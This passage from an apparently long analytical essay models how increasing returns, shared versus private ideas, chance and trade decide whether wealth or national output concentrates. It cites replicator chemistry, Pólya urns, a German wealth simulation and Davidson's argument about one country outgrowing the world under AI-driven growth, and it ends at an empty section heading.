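Even when increasing returns are too weak to stop the saver from overtaking the owner, they raise the amount the saver must grow first. If the owner starts twice as rich and reinvests at half the saver's rate, the saver must grow fourfold to draw level when ε is 0, 5.8-fold when ε is 0.5, about 19-fold when ε is 0.9, and about 150-fold when ε is 0.99.

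Increasing returns can protect a large fortune from its owner's spending. A consumer who saves half its income stays ahead of the saver for good if it starts more than 2^(1/ε) times as rich. This threshold is twice as rich at ε = 1, four times at ε = 0.5, and 1,024 times at ε = 0.1. If ε is 1 and the consumer starts four times as rich, the consumer grows at 10 percent a year at first and the saver at 5 percent. The consumer's wealth becomes infinite in the model after ten years, by which time the saver's wealth has only doubled.

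Biologists who study the origin of life reached the same criterion for competing molecules. Drawing on earlier work by Eigen and Schuster, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) describe three outcomes in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*. Exponential growth leads to survival of the fittest, because the molecule that copies itself faster eventually displaces the other, whatever the starting amounts. Growth slower than exponential leads to survival of everyone. Hyperbolic growth leads to "survival of the first", in which a molecule that already dominates can keep out a newcomer that is intrinsically better at copying itself. When ε is 1, the amount that blows up first is that of the molecule with the greater product of starting amount and rate constant. The rate constant corresponds to the reinvestment rate here.

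Unlike a molecule, which cannot buy a stake in its competitor, a saver can often buy shares in a large company or pool money with other savers. If this earns the saver the same return as the rich consumer, the saver's higher reinvestment rate lets them eventually overtake, whatever the starting sizes. A large fortune therefore protects the rich consumer only if others do not share its high returns through investment or spillovers.

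### When growth rates fall with size

When ε is negative, larger actors have lower growth rates. The formula linking R and G still holds, but G^ε shrinks toward zero as the leader grows, so R approaches 1. With ε at −0.5, a leader that starts at twice the follower's size is only 6 percent larger than the follower after growing a hundredfold.

The gap in absolute wealth can still widen. If the two start with 2 million and 1 million, the follower has about 188 million by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold to 200 million. The gap has grown from 1 million to nearly 12 million, even though the follower's share has risen from 33 percent to 49 percent.

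Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry propose that central banks use this effect against inequality by setting p below 1. At 5 percent interest, an ordinary account grows 148-fold in a century, whatever its size. With p at 0.95, an account of 1 euro grows 87-fold and one of a billion euros only 5.5-fold. However, a billionaire could avoid the lower rate by splitting the fortune into many small accounts. When ε is positive, owners have an incentive to merge instead.

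Convergence to equal shares also requires equal reinvestment. If the first actor reinvests at s1 and the second at s2, the ratio of the first's size to the second's approaches (s1/s2)^(−1/ε), regardless of their starting sizes. If the saver reinvests twice as much as the spender, the ratio settles at 4 when ε is −0.5, which leaves the spender with a fifth of the total. When ε is −0.1, it settles at 1,024, and the spender has about 0.1%.

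Mild diminishing returns therefore do little to preserve the spender's share. In the earlier example of an economy in which land earns 5 percent of income and technology is fixed, ε is about −0.05. If we treat each owner as a separate economy of that kind, the ratio of the saver's wealth to the spender's doesn't level off until it reaches about a million. It passes 100 after about 15 doublings of the saver's wealth, compared with 13 under exponential growth. The spender keeps at least one percent of the total in the long run only if ε is about −0.15 or lower.

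Chemistry and geometry can produce diminishing returns that strong. The first artificial self-copying molecule, a six-base strand of DNA reported in 1986, followed the law with ε = −0.5, according to von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry. Some copies stuck together and became inactive, and this happened more as their concentration rose.

Kamimura and Kaneko found a geometric cause in simulations of two kinds of molecule that help to copy each other. Because two molecules must meet before either can be copied, their numbers should grow hyperbolically, with ε at 1, and they did when copying was slow. When copying was fast, the molecules formed a crowded cluster with no room inside for new ones, so it grew mainly at the edge. The number of molecules then rose roughly as the square of time in two dimensions and as the cube in three, which corresponds to an ε of −1/2 and −1/3. If two separate clusters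 grew this way and one had twice the rate constant of the other, the ratio of their sizes would settle at 4 in two dimensions and 8 in three.

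## Early leads, better growth rates and chance

The exponent ε determines whether the rich consumer or the poorer saver wins. It also separates Kamimura and Kaneko's three outcomes for competing molecules: survival of everyone, survival of the fittest and survival of the first. Let the amount A of a molecule grow according to dA/dt = k × A^n, where k is a rate constant and n = 1 + ε.

Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, give an equation that accounts for all three outcomes. They model molecules in a tank with a steady inflow of raw material and a steady outflow of everything in the tank. A type grows only if the concentration of raw material exceeds A^(1−n)/κ, where κ is the type's rate constant divided by the outflow rate.

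When n is below 1, this requirement falls toward zero as the type gets rarer, so a rare type can always recover. When n is 1, the requirement is 1/κ whatever the type's size. The type with the highest κ then uses up raw material until the others can no longer replace what they lose. When n is above 1, the requirement rises without limit as the type gets rarer, which keeps newcomers out even if their κ is higher.

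### Limits to the survival of everybody

Every type is guaranteed to survive when n is below 1 only because the power law unrealistically gives a vanishingly rare type an infinite growth rate. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, replaced the power law with a model of what slows the molecules down. Two strands of the same type can stick together, and a paired strand cannot be copied. Strands of a rare type seldom meet each other, so the type grows exponentially at a finite maximum rate. It dies out if the outflow removes molecules faster than that.

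In the model, adding one type that always grows exponentially sets the outflow rate equal to that type's growth rate, which eliminates every type with a lower maximum growth rate. If the total amount of molecules increases further, only the exponential type increases, and the amounts of the surviving slower-than-exponential types stay the same.

The same limit applies to diminishing returns on wealth. They preserve a small owner's share only if being small raises the owner's growth rate to the average. A fund that never grows faster than 6 percent, however small it is, will keep losing share to one that grows at 8 percent at every size.

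A type with a higher exponent doesn't always win either. Suppose an exponential type (n = 1) with a rate constant κ of 1 competes with a type that has an n of 1/2 and a κ of 2. Alone, the exponential type survives if the inflow contains more than 1 unit of raw material. With the other type present, it needs more than 5 units, according to Sakref and Rivoire's formula, because the other type's higher rate constant lets it use up the material first.

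### The hypercycle threshold

The standard example of n = 2 is the *hypercycle*, which the chemist Manfred Eigen proposed in 1971. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, describe it as a ring of self-copying molecules in which each helps make the next and the last helps make the first. Copying requires both a molecule and a helper, so the whole ring grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its concentration. Sakref and Rivoire say that no experiment has yet demonstrated faster-than-exponential growth in such molecules.

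Let z_a and z_b be the shares of two competing types, with z_a + z_b = 1, and let c_a and c_b be their rate constants. Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, start from the rule that a type gains share when its growth rate exceeds the average:

dz_a/dt = z_a × (c_a × z_a − c_a × z_a² − c_b × z_b²).

Replacing z_a² with z_a × (1 − z_b) and collecting terms gives

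dz_a/dt = z_a × z_b × (c_a × z_a − c_b × z_b).

The sign depends only on the last bracket. Type a gains share if c_a × z_a is larger than c_b × z_b, which means that its starting share must exceed

c_b / (c_a + c_b).

A share exactly at this threshold stays there, but any disturbance sends it toward 0 or 1. The equation holds the total amount constant. If both types can grow freely, their shares follow the same path but move along it faster as the total increases.

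Suppose type a is three times as good as type b, with c_a = 3 and c_b = 1. The threshold for a is then a starting share of 25 percent, so a loses if it starts with 20 units and b starts with 80. The table shows what happens when both grow freely.

| Growth of b since the start | Amount of b | Amount of a | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fold | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2-fold | 160 | 32 | 17% |
| 10-fold | 800 | 62 | 7% |
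| 100-fold | 8,000 | 78 | 1% |

When b reaches infinity, a has only quadrupled from its start of 20 units against b's 80. If a had started with 30 units against b's 70, it would have won. If growth were exponential and a grew three times as fast as b, a would catch up with b from 20 units by the time b had doubled, and would win from any starting share above zero.

A new type usually starts with a tiny share, but even a newcomer a hundred times as good as an established hypercycle must start with about 1 percent of the total to displace it. Mariano and Fontanari call the victory of one hypercycle a "once-forever" decision for this reason. Szostak and colleagues report that Eigen and his collaborator Peter Schuster used the idea to explain why all life shares one genetic code.

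As in the contest between the consumer and the saver, weaker increasing returns make the threshold much lower. With ε at 0.1, a type that is three times as good can start 59,000 times smaller and still win. So an early lead is enough to beat better competitors only if increasing returns are strong or the competitors are just slightly better.

### When luck beats a better growth rate

Equations like these always give the same winner from the same starting point, but in small populations chance can reverse the result even when growth is exponential. Mariano and Fontanari simulated a population of fixed size in which a randomly chosen molecule may replace another with a copy of itself. The results fit a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. If two types each start with half the population and one grows 2 percent faster, the formula gives the faster-growing type a 27 percent chance of losing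 in a population of 100 and about a 1 in 20,000 chance in a population of 1,000.

When the two types have equal growth rates, one of them still ends up with everything. The probability that a given type takes over equals its starting share.

Urn models extend this to growing totals. The economist W. Brian Arthur suggested them for competing technologies, such as electric and hydrogen cars. Each new buyer chooses a technology at random, but buyers are more likely to choose one that many others already own, for example because it has more charging stations. Buyers correspond to the balls in Oliveira's process, so an actor that already has n units gets the next one with probability proportional to n^p, where p is 1 + ε. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, also multiply n^p by a constant for each actor's intrinsic attractiveness.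 Their results closely match the classification of molecules:

| p | Equally attractive actors | Actors that differ in attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shares become equal | Each share settles at a fixed value above zero |
| 1 | Shares settle at random values | The most attractive actor's share approaches 100% |
| Above 1 | One random actor gets every unit after some step | The same, and any actor may win |

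When p is above 1 and the actors start out large, the winner is almost certainly the one that wins under the deterministic rule.

### The race between random clocks

The proof of monopoly replaces the urn with independent clocks, one for each actor. When an actor's clock rings, that actor gets a unit. If an actor holds n units, the wait until its clock next rings is exponentially distributed with rate n^p.

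Two properties of exponential waits make this race equivalent to the urn. First, the chance that a particular clock rings next equals its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the urn's probability. Second, exponential waits are memoryless, meaning that however long a clock has been running, its remaining wait has the same distribution as a new wait, so the other clocks don't need to be reset after one rings.

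When p is above 1, the waits on each clock add up to a finite total. For example, if p is 2 and an actor starts with one unit, the expected total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64. Two such random totals are equal with probability zero, so one clock finishes first. The urn hands out units in the order of the rings, so the slower actor gets no units from rings after that time. If p is 1 or less, the expected total is infinite and every actor keeps receiving units forever.

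### How late monopoly can come

The proof shows that monopoly begins at some finite step but gives no upper limit on that step. If two actors start with one unit each, the chance that a given actor receives every later unit is the product of its chances at each step. The chance that either actor does so is the sum for the two, which is 54 percent when p is 2 and about 1 in 12,000 when p is 1.1.

Oliveira shows that the probability that the loser receives more than n units falls only in proportion to n^(1−p). When p is 2, this probability halves each time n doubles. When p is 1.1, n must increase 1,024-fold to halve it. The loser always receives a finite number of units, but when p is 2 or less, the distribution's tail is so heavy that the average is infinite. The probability that the two actors are still fairly even after n units, for example with the eventual loser holding at least 40 percent,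 falls at the same rate.

Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, extended this result to any number of actors with different strengths of feedback. They found that, among the losers, those with the weakest feedback are the most likely to collect many units. This is because an actor with strong feedback usually loses after a long wait early on, when it has few units. If it had collected many, its waits would have become so short that it would probably have won.

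Once the actors are large, even a small lead is hard to reverse. Oliveira proves that if one actor has 52 percent of a large total, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51 percent. In another result, which Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, an actor only 0.23 percent larger than its rival has about a 98 percent chance of becoming the monopolist when p is 2 and a million units have already been distributed.

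These odds depend on what counts as a unit. Luck averages out in a fortune of a million small independent gains, but it matters a great deal in one that rests on a few large bets.

### A simulation of German wealth

In *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn*, Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) adapted the urn to household wealth. Each of their 10,000 simulated agents represents about 7,000 German adults. New wealth arrives in units worth 10 euros. The model divides 30 percent of each unit, representing savings from wages, among all agents in fixed proportions taken from German wage data. The other 70 percent, representing the return on capital, goes to one random agent. Each agent's chance of receiving it is proportional to its wealth raised to the power 1.1.

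The agents start with one unit of wealth on average, and the simulation runs for 228 million steps, until average wealth reaches the German level of 2021. Four runs with different starting distributions gave Gini coefficients (0 for perfect equality, 1 if one person owns everything) between 0.72 and 0.76, compared with 0.75 in Germany. The richest 1 percent held between 25 and 34 percent of wealth, compared with 29 percent in Germany. Increasing returns mattered only for this group, since a scaled-up wage distribution fitted the German data nearly as well for everyone else.

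The exponent of 1.1 corresponds to an ε of 0.1, so monopoly takes a very long time. If the economy grows at 3 percent a year, the number of agents still gaining share falls to one only after another 785 years. In the final state, the richest agent owns 46 percent of all wealth, and the others hold the rest because they keep receiving wages.

Wages can prevent a runaway lead. In the model, two agents with equal wages end up equally wealthy, whatever their starting wealth, if the wage share is above (p − 1)/p. This threshold is 9 percent when p is 1.1 and 50 percent when p is 2. In an economy where machines do all the work, owners would have no wages to prevent a runaway lead.

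The good fit is weak evidence that returns rise with wealth, because the simulation was built to reproduce the wealth distribution. Gottfried and Großkinsky found the exponent that made the observed distribution most nearly stable, 1.07, and rounded it up. They also tested one alternative, in which returns don't depend on wealth but people with higher wages invest more skilfully. When the skill differences were large enough to match the share of the richest 0.01 percent, the simulation gave the top 1 percent about 41 percent of wealth, far above the actual 29 percent. This counts against that link between wages and skill, but it doesn't rule out skill differences unrelated to wages.

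### Concentration from chance alone

Luck is another possible explanation, but the simulation does not test it properly. It uses units of 10 euros, so a millionaire's gains and losses largely average out. Real investors can gain or lose a fifth of their wealth in a year, however rich they are.

Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and has the same expected growth rate at every size, so that ε is zero. Let each person's annual growth vary independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percent in logarithms. The logarithm of wealth then follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation after t years is 0.2 × √t. The share of the richest 1 percent is

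Φ(0.2 × √t − 2.33),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Years | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 225 | 75% |

This economy reaches the German figure of 29 percent after about 78 years, without any increasing returns or differences in skill. Concentration keeps rising after that unless something counteracts it, such as taxes or the division of estates among heirs. High or even rising concentration therefore does not show that ε is positive.

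The past growth rates of the rich can also be misleading. In the same example, the wealth of those in the top 1 percent after a century has grown about 5 percentage points a year faster than the median person's. Yet their expected growth in the following year is the same as everyone else's. To detect a positive ε, researchers must rank people by wealth at the start of a period and then compare how fast their wealth grows during it.

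Changes of leader also help distinguish luck from other causes. When luck alone separates two fortunes, the logarithm of their ratio is a random walk, so the lead keeps changing hands, although the gaps between changes can be very long. In the urn with p above 1, the lead eventually stops changing. But a lasting difference in skill or saving also produces a permanent leader, so a fortune could stay on top for generations because of its size or because of how its owners manage it.

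## Whether the gains from ideas go to their owner or to the whole economy

In urn models and hyperbolic races, an actor's size speeds up only its own growth. This assumption requires large owners to have an advantage that makes each of their dollars more productive and that smaller owners can't get. Growth economists usually trace increasing returns to ideas, and other people can often use an idea without paying its inventor.

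### One design for any number of factories

A good is *rival* if one person's use of it limits another's. Machines, land and working hours are rival. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it once someone has paid to create it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) bases a theory of growth on this difference. Jones (2019) illustrates it with oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. The recipe doesn't get scarcer as more parents use it.

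In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. A factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory and another 100 workers double output without any more design work. If the engineers had spent twice as long, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would produce three times the original storage capacity.

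If A stands for ideas, X for all rival inputs and F for the output they produce, then

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X) and F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X).

Production has constant returns to scale in rival inputs alone, and increasing returns when ideas are included. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas and the number of machines per person (Jones 2004, *Growth and Ideas*). A larger economy can support more research, and everyone in it can use the results. In models of this kind, a change in population generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income in the long run (Jones 1998, *Growth*).

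If competition forced the firm to sell each drive for what it costs to make one more, revenue would cover the wages and the interest on the factory but leave nothing to pay for the design. To be paid for the design, an inventor must be able to charge more than that, which means keeping others from using it freely. Romer calls technology "partially excludable" for this reason. How well inventors can exclude others determines how much a design adds to ε and how much to ψ.

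### How large the exponent could be

Jones's equations for ideas can be adapted to an economy in which machines do all production and research. The resulting exponents are calculations and not published estimates. Let X be total capital, with a fixed fraction of it doing research. Each unit of capital in production yields A^σ of output, where σ measures how much ideas help production, so capital increases in proportion to X × A^σ. New ideas arrive in proportion to X × A^(1−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the second expression by the first removes time:

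dA/dX = k × A^(1−β−σ),

where k is a constant. Integrating shows that A^(σ+β) is proportional to X once the economy has grown well beyond its starting size. The productivity of capital, A^σ, then rises as X to the power

σ / (σ + β).

Romer's model sets β to zero, which makes this exponent 1. But in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) point out that American research employment has increased greatly without faster productivity growth. They find this consistent with a β of about 1 in a type of model that Jones proposed in 1995. If σ is also 1, the exponent is 0.5, so a fourfold increase in capital doubles the growth rate. If β is 3 instead, the exponent is 0.25.

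The same derivation works for a single owner who keeps every idea secret and learns nothing from others, except that X is that owner's capital and the exponent is ε instead of ψ. The strength of the feedback depends on how useful ideas are and how hard they are to find, and secrecy determines who benefits from it.

### A clock that everyone shares

Suppose that all owners can use every idea as soon as anyone has it. Owner i then grows at the rate

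g_i = s_i × a × X^ψ,

where a is a constant. Everything except the reinvestment rate s_i is the same for everybody. Imagine a clock, τ, that runs at the speed a × X^ψ and so speeds up as the economy grows. Measured on this clock, each owner grows at the constant rate s_i:

x_i = x_i0 × e^(s_i × τ).

This is ordinary exponential growth. If the leader reinvests at s1 and the follower at s2, eliminating τ gives

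R = R0 × G^(1 − s2/s1),

which doesn't contain ψ. Owners with equal reinvestment rates keep their starting shares, even if the whole economy blows up. With reinvestment rates of 1 and 0.5 and an equal start, R = G^0.5, and the saver needs 13.3 doublings to reach a ratio of 100, exactly as under exponential growth.

The calendar time is very different. The table assumes that the saver and the spender start with equal wealth and that the saver's wealth initially grows fast enough to double in a year.

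| ψ | Saver's doublings until R = 100 | Years until R = 100 | Blow-up time | Saver's doubling time when R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | never | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 15.3 years | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 3.34 | 3.38 years | 5 days |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.77 | 1.77 years | 1.7 hours |

When ψ is positive, the clock reaches infinity at the blow-up time, and the spender's share falls to zero by then. The spender's wealth also becomes infinite at that time, but it grows more slowly. If returns instead depend on an owner's own size, the spender's wealth is still finite at the blow-up time.

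When the gains from ideas go to their owner, the relative wealth of two owners who reinvest equally stops changing once both reach the maximum growth rate. When the gains go to the whole economy, the saver continues to pull ahead of the spender even at the maximum rate, because the saver still reinvests twice as much. If wealth can never double in less than a month, the 13.3 doublings needed for dominance take at least 13 months.

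The argument applies to anything that multiplies everyone's return equally. In Trammell and Korinek's model of self-replicating machines, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year may rise as technology improves. If the return starts at 10 percent and rises by 2 percent of its value each year, the saver takes 52 years instead of 92 to reach 100 times the spender's wealth. Wealth still does not blow up in finite time, because the return is finite at every date.

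*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises productivity in others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. If such an explosion raised every owner's return equally, owners who reinvested the same fraction of their returns would keep the same shares of wealth.

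### Spending from income or from wealth

The shared clock speeds up the spender's decline only if the spender consumes a fixed fraction of its income. Suppose instead that one owner consumes 1 percent of its wealth each year and another consumes 3 percent. If the return is r percent, their wealth grows at r − 1 and r − 3 percent, so the difference is always 2 percentage points. If they start with equal wealth, the first owner takes 230 years to become 100 times as rich as the second, whether r is 5 or 500. If the economy blew up after 15 years, the first owner would be only 35 percent richer.

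Which case applies depends on why the owners save differently. In the standard model of investors who plan ahead, which Trammell and Korinek use, an investor's consumption grows at the rate

(r − δ) / η,

where δ measures impatience and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value to the investor. If two owners have the same η but different δ, the gap between their growth rates doesn't depend on r. As returns rise, the fraction of income that each reinvests approaches 1/η, which is the same for both, and the more impatient owner loses share no faster than before.

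If owners differ in η, the gap between their growth rates widens as r rises. At returns far above δ, the wealth of an owner with an η of 2 grows about half as fast as that of an owner with an η of 1, much like the spender and the saver. In a boom, therefore, a desire for more wealth that never fades matters more than patience. This bears on the disagreement between Trammell and Imas about whether people tire of having more.

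### Both exponents at once

An owner usually keeps some advantages private and shares others. With both exponents,

g_i = c × s_i × x_i^ε × X^ψ.

The total X is still common to everyone, so a clock that runs at the speed X^ψ removes it:

dx_i/dτ = c × s_i × x_i^(1+ε).

This is the equation for two isolated actors, with τ in place of calendar time, so every result that relates the size ratio to the leader's growth still holds. With ε at 0.1 and equal reinvestment, a 10 percent lead still takes 59 doublings to grow into dominance, whether ψ is 0 or 0.9. The rich consumer who reinvests at half the saver's rate must still start more than 2^(1/ε) times as large as the saver to stay ahead.

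Whether two owners who save equally separate at all depends on ε, but ε has much less effect on how quickly a saver displaces an equally rich spender. That takes 13.3 doublings when ε is 0, 11.2 at 0.1, 8.5 at 0.5 and 7.6 at 1. So we can estimate that speed even if we are fairly unsure who benefits from ideas.

Steady growth in the total doesn't rule out a positive ε either. If ε is 0.5 and ψ is −0.5, perhaps because a larger economy makes some shared resource more expensive, an owner's growth rate depends only on its share. Between two owners who reinvest equally, a 10 percent lead still becomes dominance after 15 doublings, but the economy's growth rate rises by at most 41 percent, so there is no blow-up.

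### How much of an idea's value the inventor keeps

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates that American firms capture as profit only a minuscule fraction of what technological advances are worth to society. An earlier version, from 2004, put the fraction at about 2.2 percent.

Other firms' research can both help a firm, by supplying ideas it can use, and harm it, by giving its competitors better products. Estimates based on individual firms must account for both effects. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology, using the kinds of patents they hold, and in the market, using the industries they sell to. It used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate differences in research spending that didn't result from firms'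 own prospects. The estimated return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. The social return was 57.7 percent a year and the private return 13.6 percent, compared with 55.0 and 20.7 percent in the original data.

The median firm has about 2.35 dollars of annual sales for each dollar of accumulated research. A firm's sales rise by 0.015 percent when its own accumulated research grows by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when that of firms with similar technology grows by 1 percent. The social return is the sum of these two effects multiplied by 2.35. The private return excludes the benefit to other firms but includes business taken from competitors, and this business accounts for about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points. A firm's research may therefore increase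 its market share even when it barely raises the firm's own productivity.

The same estimates give a rough idea of where increasing returns occur. If one firm doubles its capital, workforce and research, the coefficients imply that its sales rise by 79 percent, which suggests diminishing returns to a firm's own size. If firms with similar technology also double their research, its sales rise by 110 percent, which suggests slightly increasing returns for the group. The 79 percent figure probably understates the rise in production, because a growing firm may have to cut its prices and because errors in measuring capital tend to make its effect look smaller.

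The gap between 57.7 and 13.6 percent is also less certain than it looks. The formula treats all firms as equally large and equally connected, and assumes that half the harm to a competitor's market value reflects lost output. Using only the variation in research spending that comes from tax incentives reduces the estimated effect of other firms' research on market value by two thirds, but slightly increases the estimated effect on productivity, on which the social return depends.

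Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing spillovers between firms by looking at the whole economy. Suppose the United States stopped innovating for one year and then resumed. It would save the 2.7 percent of output it spends on research, but income in every later year would be 1.8 percent lower than otherwise. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the benefit of a dollar of research is

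(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3 dollars,

which corresponds to an annual return of 67 percent. If research took 20 years to pay off, the benefit would fall to 4.90 dollars and the return to 11 percent. Counting the cost of the new equipment that often goes with new ideas puts the benefit between 4.00 and 5.30 dollars.

These are average returns, calculated by attributing all productivity growth to research. The calculation doesn't divide the benefits between inventors and everyone else. But Jones and Summers note that no individual investor can earn the 67 percent return, and that anyone who could would quickly become very rich.

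### Why low capture doesn't settle the question

An inventor can gain wealth share while keeping only a small part of an idea's value. For example, suppose a firm makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and keeps 2 percent of the value of its inventions. The rest of the economy gets 98 percent of the value but is 999 times as large, so the firm gains about 20 times as much in proportion to its size. Part of that gain repays the cost of the research. If large and small firms earned the same net return on each dollar of research, ε would be zero regardless of how much of the value inventors kept. A positive ε requires the private return to rise with the owner's size.

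It could rise because a large owner gets back some of its own spillovers. If the benefits that Lucking and colleagues measured went to business owners in proportion to their holdings, someone who owned a fraction w of all businesses would earn a return on research of

13.6 + 44.1 × w percent.

An owner of 1 percent of the economy would earn 14.0 percent, hardly more than a tiny firm earns. An owner of 10 percent would earn 18.0 percent, and an owner of half the economy would earn 35.7 percent. Evidence from ordinary firms may therefore understate the advantage of an owner that already holds a large share of the economy. But Bloom and colleagues found that small firms' research benefits society less, because they tend to work in technological niches. So as firms grow, their research may also benefit outsiders more.

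### What an owner can keep private

Romer notes that owners can protect a computer program by law or by technical means, such as encryption. A patent gives the inventor exclusive use for a limited period but also publishes the design, so competitors can learn from it. Keeping the design secret prevents this until the secret gets out.

The value of keeping an idea secret depends on how fast technology is improving. If others get each idea five years late and productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year, the inventor's capital is 9 percent more productive than theirs. If productivity doubles every year, the same delay makes the inventor's capital 32 times as productive as theirs. Faster progress therefore moves some of the benefit from ψ to ε, unless copying speeds up as well.

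Exclusive control of computing power doesn't by itself create increasing returns. Computing power is rival, because a chip running one owner's program can't run another's at the same time, and twice as many chips do twice as much work. Increasing returns appear when the chips produce something reusable, such as software that the owner can copy onto all its machines. Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add, which takes as much work to teach the second person as the first. Software that can add is like the design, because a second copy costs almost nothing. Private data is also reusable. An owner with more machines gets more out of the same program or data, so keeping them private favours large owners.

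Selling access changes the result. An owner who rents out a program also earns money when it runs on other people's machines, and customers gain whenever the program is worth more to them than its price. Even if a large firm keeps all the profit from its ideas, its small shareholders can earn the same percentage return as its large shareholders.

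## The argument that one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the fullest case for increasing returns that belong to a single economy. His 2025 essay, the source of several earlier examples, asks whether a country could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, just by outgrowing everyone else. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

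Davidson's first premise is that growth becomes superexponential once AI and robots can replace human labour, because an economy can then use its output to build more workers. This restores the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. His second premise is that each economy's growth depends on its own output, as in the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. If both premises hold, the largest economy's share of world output approaches 100 percent.

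Davidson puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output and China at about 20 percent. If both were isolated, American output would be 100 times China's once it had grown 396-fold, which is slightly less than nine doublings. The first premise alone could not produce this result, because if growth accelerated equally in all countries, the ratio would stay at 1.25. Most of the objections Davidson considers are therefore about the second premise.

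### Trade and the need for a majority

When countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would start with an economy three times as large as America's. With ε at 1, its output would become infinite by the time American output had grown by 50 percent. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

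Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, a period that includes the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States slightly over 70 percent of world output. The same increase in China's ratio would raise its share from 20 percent to two thirds.

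The analogy is loose, since Britain took 400 years and ended up with less than a tenth of world output. But the United States would only have to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half of the world total. If its output doubled every year and everyone else's doubled every two years, that would take a little over three years.

Davidson doubts that the United States could instead gain a majority by negotiating trade with other countries one at a time. Its bargaining position would be weak, because without trade its share would shrink toward zero. An alliance is another route to a majority, since his figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent.

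In the model, a side that starts with a bare majority still wins, but it has to grow much more to do so than a side that starts with a large majority. The table shows how many times the larger side's output must double before it is 100 times the smaller side's.

| Larger side's starting share | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% (the alliance) | 12.3 | 19.6 | 82 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 10.6 | 38 |
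| 73% (the United States after an eightfold gain) | 5.9 | 7.7 | 25 |

### The cost of separating

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off from trade would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output wouldn't change, so it could still outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that keep it ahead.

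He suggests that the loss might amount to a few weeks of slower growth. That holds only if growth is already extremely fast. If ε is 1, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. An economy that had been doubling every week would take almost three weeks to recover, but one that had been doubling every year would take almost three years.

The losses might also be unequal. A leader with 73 percent of world output would keep its majority unless separation cut its output by a factor of 2.7 relative to everyone else's. The alliance with 50.5 percent would lose its majority if its output fell by 2 percent relative to everyone else's.

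### Why the majority might split again

Davidson also considers whether a majority would want to set this precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Repeating this leaves 14 people, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, who are equal and cannot outgrow each other. Someone who joins the first majority without knowing who will be in the later ones has a 2 in 51 chance of being among the last two. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

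Davidson gives several reasons why the objection might fail. People sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do, and AI might help members of a bloc make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology could unite the first majority without giving any smaller group a reason to break away, and a national government could stop part of its economy from seceding. The last reason depends on the government staying stronger than the richest faction in the country.

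Limited room for growth also protects members of the first majority. With ε at 1, each split takes 7 to 11 doublings to produce a ratio of 100, and all seven splits together take about 61. Davidson estimates that capturing all of the Sun's energy could multiply output by a billion, which is about 30 doublings. If growth ended there, the process would stop during the third split, while 14 people were pulling away from 12.

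### Copying by those who are behind

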